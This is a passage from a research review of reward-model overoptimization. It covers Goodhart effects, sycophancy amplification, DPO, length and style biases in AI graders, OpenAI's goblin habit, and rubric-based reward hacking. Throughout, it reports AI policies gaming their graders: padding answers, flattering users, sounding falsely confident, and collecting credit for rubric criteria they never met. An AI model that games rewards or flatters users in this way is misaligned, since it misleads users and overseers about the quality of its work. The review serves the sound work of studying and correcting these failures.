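In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, and on the usual scale that gap means the earlier version would win about 85% of comparisons with the later one. By the end, training against a judge with no special training had produced a slightly better policy, at 542.

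The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the judges that gave only a verdict produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. An earlier version of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Accuracy on held-out pairs, a standard check on a grader, measures its errors on the kind of text it has already seen, while overoptimization depends on its errors on text the policy has yet to write. Making the judge larger did help, even when it was already bigger than the policy.

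Raychev and colleagues also found a reason to distrust the gold ratings. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated version of a policy opened with the same line. The gold model, like raters who compare two replies at a time, could not penalize this repetition. A different, much larger judge compared policies from the two kinds of training and preferred the verdict-only policies in 42 of 80 cases, too close to half to confirm the advantage.

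### How much optimization a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the curve changes with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

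The gain is limited by the amount of optimization or the amount of data, whichever is smaller, so past a certain point more of one is useless without more of the other.

Their argument treats answers as random draws whose gold scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws beats the average by about σ√(2 ln N), so the gain rises very slowly with the number of candidates. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and they carry no information about any others. If a fraction p of the answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain can't exceed

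σ√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

For example, with 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is about 7.6, so allowing much more than 7.6 nats of KL would gain nothing. Doubling the comparisons would justify only about 0.7 nats more.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for one based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line. A curve based on ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The advantage of √(ln M) was clearer for the larger proxies.

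The evidence that returns diminish steeply is therefore strong, but the exact formula is less certain. The number of prompts also grew from 2 to 1,000 as the number of comparisons increased, so some of the benefit may have come from greater variety. The theory puts a ceiling on the gain but doesn't explain why the gold score falls after its peak. Like Gao and colleagues, the researchers used no human raters. They selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy.

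The noisy labels help test what raters contribute. About a third of the labels were reversed at random, and the peak still followed nearly the same kind of curve. A mistake that most raters share would not average out as these random errors did.

### When a small KL divergence gives no protection

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that keeping the KL divergence low, the simple precaution these results suggest, can fail completely. The paper treats the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. The errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

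Suppose the chance of an error above t among the starting policy's answers is 1/t³. An error above 100 then occurs in one answer in a million. A policy could give such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. This would raise its average reward by more than a point, with a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats from the starting policy. It could get a similar gain with a divergence of about 0.002 nats by giving answers with errors above 10,000 once in every 10,000 replies. The divergence needed approaches zero as the errors become more extreme. Kwa and colleagues extend this reasoning to show that some policies can have an arbitrarily high reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, yet be no more useful than the starting policy.

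If the chance of a large error shrinks exponentially instead, as e^(−t), the same two changes require about 0.94 and 1.0 nats, so the policy can no longer make them with very little KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that when such light-tailed errors are also unrelated to true utility, and utility has a light tail but no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty keeps increasing the policy's true utility.

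The researchers tested two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and by searching for strings with unusually high scores. The results mostly suggested that the reward distributions had light tails. A policy that used the best string from the search 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points of reward, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, so it can't rule out others that exploit the reward more effectively.

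If the tails are light, heavy-tailed error doesn't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think it probably happened because error and utility are related, so the answers the proxy overrates most also tend to be bad. This fits the example of answers that grow too long. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Very extreme scores would be hard to blame on raters. A 10-point gap between two answers corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1, which nobody could establish by asking people to compare the two. Capping the score prevents this particular failure. A judge's rating from 1 to 10 is already capped, as is the share of a rubric's criteria that an answer meets.

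### When the grader copies people perfectly

Consider an experiment like Gao and colleagues', but with the raters as the gold standard. If the reward model reproduced the raters' choices exactly, the proxy and gold scores would be identical and the curve would never turn down. The policy could still end up far from what the raters' choices suggest, because optimization amplifies small preferences.

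The reason lies in the usual training objective, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. (By convention β is the weight of the penalty here, and has nothing to do with the coefficient in the curves above.) For a single prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

where the sums run over all possible answers and the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. The derivative with respect to π(y) must therefore be the same constant, c, for every answer:

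r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β = c

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For two answers A and B, Z cancels:

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Suppose each prompt has a concise answer and a padded one, and 55% of raters prefer the padded one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap in their scores is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Dividing that by a penalty weight of 0.05 gives an exponent of about 4, so training multiplies the odds of padding by about e^4, or 55. If 10% of the policy's answers were padded before training, about 86% are padded afterward, even though 45% of raters prefer the concise one.

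| Penalty weight β | Factor applied to the odds | Share of padded answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.02 | 23,000 | more than 99.9% |

Raising the share of padded answers from 10% to 86% takes only about 1.6 nats of optimization, much less than the 6.25 nats at which the gold score peaked in the earlier example. The direction of the change depends on a narrow margin in rater preferences. If 55% of raters had preferred the concise answer, the share of padded answers would have dropped to about 0.2%.

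Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) stress in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that optimization can erase a minority's preference even when the reward model is perfect. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, a 51–49 split among raters is enough for the best policy to give the majority's answer every time. With the penalty, the result also depends on the starting policy, which may already strongly favor some answers. The researchers use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the minority's preference vanishes from the output.

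Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the policy gives each answer about as often as the reward model's scores imply. With the simplest version, one small model's output became nearly random text. They suggest that the reward model had given some credit to meaningless strings, which vastly outnumber sensible answers. Removing the distortion caused by optimization had exposed the policy to the reward model's errors. A second version, which applies the variety term only to text that is reasonably likely under the starting policy, avoided this problem and matched the reward model's preferences more closely than standard training did.

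The padding involves no grader error, but whether it counts as label error depends on why raters choose it. If they mistake length for thoroughness, the 0.2-point gap is label error, and training has turned a slight mistake into a dominant habit. If 55% of people like longer answers, the labels are correct and the problem is how training uses them.

How often a habit appears in a policy's output is therefore poor evidence of where the habit came from. The counseling model's habit of opening about 60% of its replies with "Okay" may reflect a slight preference among its raters, even though 60% seems far more than they could have wanted. With a penalty weight of 0.05, a habit could grow from 1% to 60% of replies if just 56% of raters slightly preferred it.

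### How a slight preference for agreement becomes sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the same formula to cases where the user states something false. Training increases the share of answers that agree with the user exactly when their average value of exp(r/β) is higher than that of answers that correct the mistake. When the penalty is strong, this reduces to comparing the two groups' average rewards. When it is weak, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can be enough to increase the share, even if agreeing answers have lower rewards on average.

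The change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the initial share of answers that agree. Training therefore has little agreement to amplify if the policy almost never agrees with a particular false claim.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap back to the raters. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the relevant quantity is the average of ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair. A few pairs in which raters firmly reject flattery can therefore outweigh many in which they mildly prefer it. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% do in the tenth. The nine pairs contribute about +0.2 each and the tenth about −2.9, so the average is slightly negative and the reward favors correction, even though most raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine of the ten pairs.

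The researchers tested how often real reward models favor agreement by taking factual questions and adding a user's wrong suggestion or an unwarranted challenge to the model's answer. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. On about 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. As n increased, best-of-n sampling made the policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the rest, as the theory predicts.

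Shapira and colleagues show in theory that raters' preferences are enough to produce sycophancy, and they conclude that it comes from those preferences and is not a failure of reward modeling. But the theory assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, and their experiment measured trained reward models without asking raters about the same answers. Some of the preference for agreement in the experiment could therefore come from errors in the reward models.

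They propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for answers that agree with a false claim, just enough to return agreement to its starting level. In the padding example, that amount would be the whole 0.2-point gap. They prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they haven't tested it. It also requires a program that can recognize such agreement, and the policy might learn to exploit that program too.

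### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods dispense with the reward model, and it might seem that a policy would then have nothing to exploit. The best known is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It rearranges the formula for the best policy to give the reward in terms of the policy itself:

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between their scores. Developers can therefore use the policy as its own reward model and fit it directly to the raters' choices, by raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

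Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset. All three methods overoptimized, with the policy's win rate rising and then falling as the KL divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. With a weak penalty, the policies were often at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest and relied most on length. The largest showed little or no decline under IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever wider one.

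These results don't separate the two kinds of error as clearly as the gold-model experiment does. People supplied the training labels and GPT-4 judged the outcome, so the fall in quality could reflect the raters' mistakes, the policy's failure to imitate the raters, and GPT-4's biases.

Rafailov and colleagues do identify one cause that doesn't involve rater error. Many different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well, just as many reward models can. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and raters compared only the first two, each of which won once. If the starting policy treats those two alike, a policy that gives each half the time fits the data perfectly, but so does one that gives each 0.5% of the time and the third answer 99% of the time. When they trained small networks on an artificial task of this sort, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences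 that had never appeared in the comparisons.

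## Which length and style biases come from human raters, and which does the grader add?

Length was one of the first style biases researchers documented in learned graders. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarizes work from 2023 and 2024 that found ordinary reward models scored longer answers higher even when the extra text didn't help. GPT-4, used as a judge, tended to favor the longer of two comparable answers. Leaderboards soon began to correct for length. AlpacaEval, where a language model compares chatbots' answers, added a length-adjusted win rate. Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, added a ranking adjusted for length and formatting.

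Chatbot Arena's votes come from people, so the need to adjust them for style suggests that style influences people as well as software. But such an adjustment only estimates how strongly length and formatting correlate with winning. It can't show whether people like length itself or the extra information that usually comes with it, or whether a grader has copied their preference or developed its own. To find out, researchers would need to show people and graders the same answers, with one feature changed and as little else as possible.

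### The same altered answers for people and graders

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions twice, with the two answers differing mainly in that feature. In one illustration, the plain answer says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, while the jargon version says that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

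GPT-4o wrote an ordinary answer, rewrote it to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites and ignored the original. Rewriting tends to make other changes too, such as smoothing the phrasing, and this procedure puts those changes in both versions.

The questions used to test for length, structure and jargon biases came from Chatbot Arena. To test for sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. To test for vagueness, they used research questions about language processing, which need specific answers.

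Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowd workers in the United States and the United Kingdom judged all the pairs except the vagueness ones, which three of the researchers judged. Four reward models then scored the same answers, and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) picked one answer from each pair. All four reward models had learned from Skywork, a public collection that combines several sets of comparisons.

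The study uses two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a grader chooses the version with the added feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the grader's choice differs from the human majority's. A grader can match people on skew and still disagree with them on every pair. If the human majority chooses the flattering answer in 50 pairs out of 100 and a grader chooses it in the other 50, both have a skew of 50%, but miscalibration is 100%.

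The reward models' results, averaged over the four, were as follows.

| Added feature | People chose it | Reward models chose it | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | About as often as the reward models | 89.5% | About 15% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | Under 50% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the reward models | About 61% | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly less often than people | About 41% |

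Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Flipping a coin would give 50%.

Structure is the only feature for which the reward models clearly reproduced a human preference. People favored the structured version about as much as the reward models did, and the two usually agreed on individual pairs. A policy that learned to write lists from these reward models would be giving people what they choose. That preference would count as label error if the lists only make the answers look better without improving them, but the study didn't test this.

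The result for length was the opposite. People preferred the shorter version in about two-thirds of the pairs, while the reward models scored the longer one higher in 60%. When the extra text added little, these raters mostly didn't mistake length for thoroughness, which is the error reward models are usually said to copy from raters.

The jargon result is worse than a simple bias toward technical terms, because the reward models predicted human choices no better than chance. They disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, while a grader that picked the jargon version at random 47.5% of the time would disagree on about 49%.

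Reward models and AI judges differ on sycophancy. People chose the flattering version about half the time. The reward models chose it at nearly the same rate, though often in different pairs, while the AI judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. One of these judges was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had recently had to make less flattering. The AI judges also differed from people on length and vagueness.

Bharadwaj and colleagues measure the correlation between how much more of a feature one answer has than the other and whether it wins. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models. They describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's. The change of sign matters more than the ratio, because it means people on the whole slightly disliked what the reward models rewarded.

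### How a slight tilt in the labels could produce a strong bias

The training labels may be part of the explanation. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one of the two answers was structured, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these shares correspond to score gaps of about 0.64 and 0.18.

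A gap of 0.18 is small, but skew measures only which answer scores higher, not by how much. A reward model that added 0.18 points for jargon and otherwise scored the two versions equally would score the jargon version higher every time. Reinforcement learning can then magnify this small gap in the policy's output, as it did with the padded answers in the earlier example.

The original raters may have chosen answers full of technical terms because those answers were also more accurate or more complete, not because they liked the jargon. Training only requires the reward model to predict the raters' choices, and technical vocabulary is easier to detect than accuracy, so the model can learn to reward the vocabulary instead. When GPT-4o adds jargon without improving the answer, people reject the jargon version in about four pairs out of five. The reward models still choose it nearly half the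 time, an error that comes from the grader even though nobody mislabeled the training data.

This explanation works less well for length. The correlation between length and the raters' choices was about the same in the training comparisons as in the rewritten pairs, where people usually preferred the shorter answer. So the labels give no obvious reason for the reward models to favor longer answers, or vaguer ones. The AI judges, which the researchers had not trained on Skywork, also differed most from people on length and vagueness. That suggests a shared cause, perhaps pretraining on similar text or later training on similar preferences. The study can't settle this, because it didn't compare reward models that differed only in whether their labels had the tilt.

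### How much weight the comparison can bear

After the researchers excluded ties and three-way splits, 85 to 98 pairs remained for each feature. With about 90 pairs, a figure like 33.7% has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The 26-point gaps for length and jargon are too large to be sampling error, but a 5-point difference between features could be.

A more serious problem is that the raters disagreed. The study counts a unanimous verdict as 100% agreement and a two-to-one verdict as 67%. The length pairs averaged 71.9%, which implies that the raters were unanimous on only about 16% of them. The same calculation gives about 22% for sycophancy and about 57% for vagueness, where the researchers were the raters. Three different raters could easily have reversed many of the majority verdicts on length.

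Suppose that for every pair, 39% of all people would choose the longer answer. A panel of three would then choose it in about 34% of pairs, close to the observed rate. A reward model that had learned the 39% exactly would always score the shorter answer higher, so it would disagree with the panels in 34% of pairs despite having no grader error. Some of the 39.4% miscalibration must therefore be noise in the human verdicts. But this noise can't explain why the reward models scored the longer answer higher in most pairs, so the difference in skew is stronger evidence of grader error.

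The edits also changed more than they were supposed to. In the study's example of added length, the longer version of a one-line answer about exercise adds advice to jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day and a remark about cortisol, and its prose is much stiffer. A rater who rejects that version may be objecting to the prose rather than the length. In the appendix, the prompt listed for removing structure is an instruction to remove agreeable language. This is probably a copying mistake, but if GPT-4o received that prompt, the structure pairs didn't differ in the way the researchers intended.

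The test requires the people who supplied the training labels, or others working under the same conditions, and these raters may not meet that requirement. The crowd workers had to justify each choice in writing and judged at most three pairs each, so they may have read more carefully than someone working through hundreds. More careful raters come closer to true quality, so part of what looks like grader error may be a mistake that the original raters would have made too. The researchers who judged vagueness knew what they were looking for and were experts on the subject of the questions.

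A newer test set, from *BiasReducer* (2026), avoids model-written edits. It draws on 140,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and keeps the pairs in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that prefers the longer answer in such a pair disagrees with a real voter about two unaltered answers. But the test can only detect wrong preferences for the longer answer, so a reward model that always preferred the shorter, plainer answer would get a perfect score.

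### What happened when researchers corrected the graders

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to train the biases away. They took Skywork comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and kept that answer labeled as the loser. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature, some of them ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10 points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed.

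Nearly all of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, where miscalibration fell by about 23 and 17 points. It fell by only 3 points for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Only the changes for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. Still, we would expect this pattern if new labels correct the grader's errors but don't help with a preference that people share. Every corrected example had the feature in the losing response, so training pushed the reward models away from structure even though people liked it.

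No person had judged the new pairs. The researchers assumed that adding jargon or a list to the worse answer would never make it the better one. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it replaces the raters' judgment of jargon and lists with the researchers' own.

Attempts to remove a reward model's preference for length can overshoot. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five recent reward models on grade-school math problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (averaging 171 words), and a padded version of the correct answer (averaging 477 words). An unbiased grader should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, padded or not. An older reward model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several of the newest models showed the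 opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length.

Hardly any rater who could check the arithmetic would choose a wrong answer because it was shorter, so this preference for shorter answers is very likely grader error. An attempt to remove a different bias probably introduced it.

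Fein and colleagues also found that all five reward models they tested preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer was the hedged one, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The researchers didn't ask people about these answers, so human raters may share this bias.

It becomes important when a developer penalizes length. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small Llama model with one of the same reward models and subtracted points for every 100 tokens (word pieces) in an answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident. The Llama model got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, though its multiple-choice accuracy held steady. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. The Llama model could no longer raise its score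 by writing longer answers, and training apparently pushed it to sound more confident instead, which the reward model also favored.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether a bias has been removed or has moved to another feature. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set, because the new exploit appears only in answers that the retrained policy later writes. They reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases, and none reported the evidence needed to tell the difference. The steady RewardBench scores after Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining are therefore only mildly reassuring, since nobody trained a policy against the repaired reward models.

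### Judges differ in how much they favor length

If AI judges only passed on a human preference for long answers, they should all show it to roughly the same degree. The April 2026 study *Judging the Judges* tested five judges on 50 pairs, each consisting of a short answer and the same answer padded with filler. Its score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so 0 means no preference.

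| Judge | Developer | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, each score could be off by as much as 0.28, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers may be chance. The difference between Claude and Llama is too large to be chance. All five judges could also tell when the extra length mattered. When one answer was complete and the other was the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, they chose the complete one 88% to 100% of the time.

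The prompt also changed the results. When the study asked the judges to reason step by step and score five criteria before choosing, GPT-4o's preference for padding rose from −0.04 to +0.28, and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14. The extra instructions didn't change the models' weights, so the bias depends on both the model and the prompt. A developer who measures the bias under one prompt and trains under another may get a policy that pads more or less than expected.

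Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, seem to contradict this. They tested 21 judges, including the same five models, on ordinary pairs of answers from MT-Bench and found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge and 0.001 for Llama. The different pairs probably explain the different results. In ordinary pairs, length varies along with everything else that makes an answer good or bad, which can hide a preference for filler. Norman and colleagues also limit their finding to a single set of judging instructions. The padded pairs are more relevant to training, because a policy under optimization can produce answers that differ mainly in padding, even if such answers are rare in a benchmark.

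*Judging the Judges* also complicates the finding that people and graders both like structure. On pairs with the same content in plain prose or in Markdown (a simple code for headings, bullets and bold type), four of the five judges chose Markdown 73% to 97% of the time. Two human readers chose it 57% of the time. One of them was the study's author, they saw only 30 pairs, and they agreed with each other on barely half of them. Even so, 57% is far below the roughly 90% of the time that crowd workers chose structured answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study. The rewriting in that study may have reorganized the content as well as formatting it, and readers would have more reason to value reorganization.

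The preference for Markdown also depended heavily on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose Markdown every time on math questions, but Claude had no preference in creative writing. The judges may partly be responding to a real convenience, since steps in a calculation are easier to follow in a list. Human preference for formatting probably depends on the subject as well, and a single percentage for "people" doesn't show that.

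### OpenAI's goblins

All of these studies test graders outside the companies' own training runs. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a style habit that reached the public. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. The word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. OpenAI didn't find this alarming at the time, but the increase was larger and easier to trace with GPT-5.4.

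Most of the goblin mentions came from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, an option users could choose that instructed the model to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. They mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did.

The instructions alone didn't explain why mentions of goblins had increased from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. If the words had made no difference, we would expect about half.

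OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit didn't stay there. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. OpenAI also describes a loop that could have reinforced the spread. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for later training, so a habit that earned high scores in one round becomes something to imitate in the next. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

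In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, and goblin mentions dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to avoid them.

OpenAI's account explains well how the habit grew, but it doesn't specify what kind of grader produced the Nerdy reward, so we can't tell whether the policy was exploiting people or a program. If the grader was a reward model fitted to human choices, the raters may have enjoyed the goblins, or the model may have learned an accidental association. If it was an AI judge that checked answers against a description of the personality, a goblin metaphor could fully satisfy a request for playful language. The fault would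 then be criteria error, because the description didn't mention that a joke stops being funny when it's repeated.

The most direct of the four tests would be to show raters pairs of answers, one with the creatures and one without. OpenAI reports no such test, but it does say that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. This suggests that a rater comparing one pair might well have preferred the answer with the goblin. The habit became hard to miss only as it grew from one model to the next.

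OpenAI also doesn't describe training several graders on the same data. The 76.2% figure describes one reward signal across many datasets, not agreement between graders. This signal stood out from the others, but that is weak evidence too, because the others presumably measured different things, such as whether the answer was correct.

The repair also doesn't show whether the preference for the habit came from human raters or from the grader, because removing the reward and filtering the words would reduce the habit in either case. OpenAI was fixing a product, so it had no need to try repairs that might have distinguished between these causes.

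The raccoons and trolls suggest that the reward favored a kind of whimsy more than one particular word. But OpenAI found those creatures in the training examples and doesn't report how the reward scored them. It also compared whole answers, and those with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. To separate the effect of "goblin" from that of the rest of the answer, a developer could use Bharadwaj and colleagues' method: replace "goblin" with "small bug", leave everything else unchanged, and score the answer again.

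Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether people prefer text containing words that language models overuse. They first compared Llama before its training on human preferences with the version released to users. The released version used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, up from 0.6. They then showed people 30 pairs of scientific abstracts of equal length, one with many such overused words and one with few. They recruited participants from English-speaking countries in the Global South, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workers AI companies hire. After they excluded nearly half the participants, mainly for failing attention checks, 4,039 choices remained. Participants chose the abstract with more overused words 52.4% of the time.

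That preference is too slight for any single rater to notice, and it is statistically significant only because there were thousands of choices. Under the formula for the best policy, a 52.4–47.6 split multiplies the odds of the favored wording by about 7 when the penalty weight is 0.05 and by about 120 when it is 0.02. If human raters were behind the Nerdy reward, they could have had an equally slight preference for goblins without knowing it.

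## What changes when an AI grades against a written rubric or constitution?

When an AI grades against a written rubric, the cause of a wrong score is easier to trace than with a reward model, because anyone can read the criteria and check the answer against them again. If the second check changes the score, that suggests the grader made a mistake, but if it confirms a high score for a bad answer, that suggests the criteria are flawed.

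In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met:

R = Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and gᵢ is 1 if the judge decides the answer meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. If a criterion describes something to avoid, an answer meets it by avoiding that thing.

Suppose the question is "What causes the seasons?" A short answer explains that Earth's axis is tilted, so sunlight falls more directly on a given place at some times of year than at others. A padded answer takes 12 sentences to cover every related topic, and adds that Earth is closest to the Sun in July. (It is closest in January.)

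| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that Earth's axis is tilted | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains how the tilt affects sunlight | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Names the solstices and equinoxes | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Notes that the hemispheres have opposite seasons | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gives an example of a place with little seasonal change | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Uses headings | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Makes no false claims | 2 | 2 | 0 |
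| Total | 20 | 11 | 18 |

The padded answer wins by 90% to 55%, and the judge has made no mistake. The short answer would win only if the last criterion had a weight above 9, the combined weight of the two criteria that explain the seasons. If the judge also overlooked the claim about July, the padded answer would score 100%. Those last 10 points would be grader error, and the rest of the problem would be criteria error.

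### When the judge misapplies the criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured both kinds of error. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions, with rubrics written by language models. The judge was GPT-4o mini in some runs and the stronger, more expensive GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same criteria but had no influence on training. On the untrained model's answers, the weaker judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger judge agreed on 92% of both.

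Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. They then calculated the weighted share of these that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the policy's new credit was for criteria that no panel member thought it had met. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise. The policy's score on HealthBench rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7%, while the weak judge's scores kept rising. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.9% and stayed near that level.

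The researchers used language models to sort more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only some parts of the criterion, as it might if an answer named the solstices but not the equinoxes. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer implied but never stated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related point in place of the one the criterion required. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both.

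These mistakes depend on what an answer says, unlike the reward for opening with "Okay". A hurried human examiner might make them too, but the researchers didn't have people grade these answers.

The panel isn't a perfect reference either. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well several models agreed with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the panel members and the strong training judge all scored between 79 and 81. Some of the 15–28% of new credit that the panel rejected under the strong judge may therefore have been deserved. The rise under the weak judge is better evidence of exploitation, because the same panel found no such rise under the strong one. The researchers trained only one policy in each setting, so they don't know how much these figures would vary between runs.

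### When the judge is right and the answer is worse

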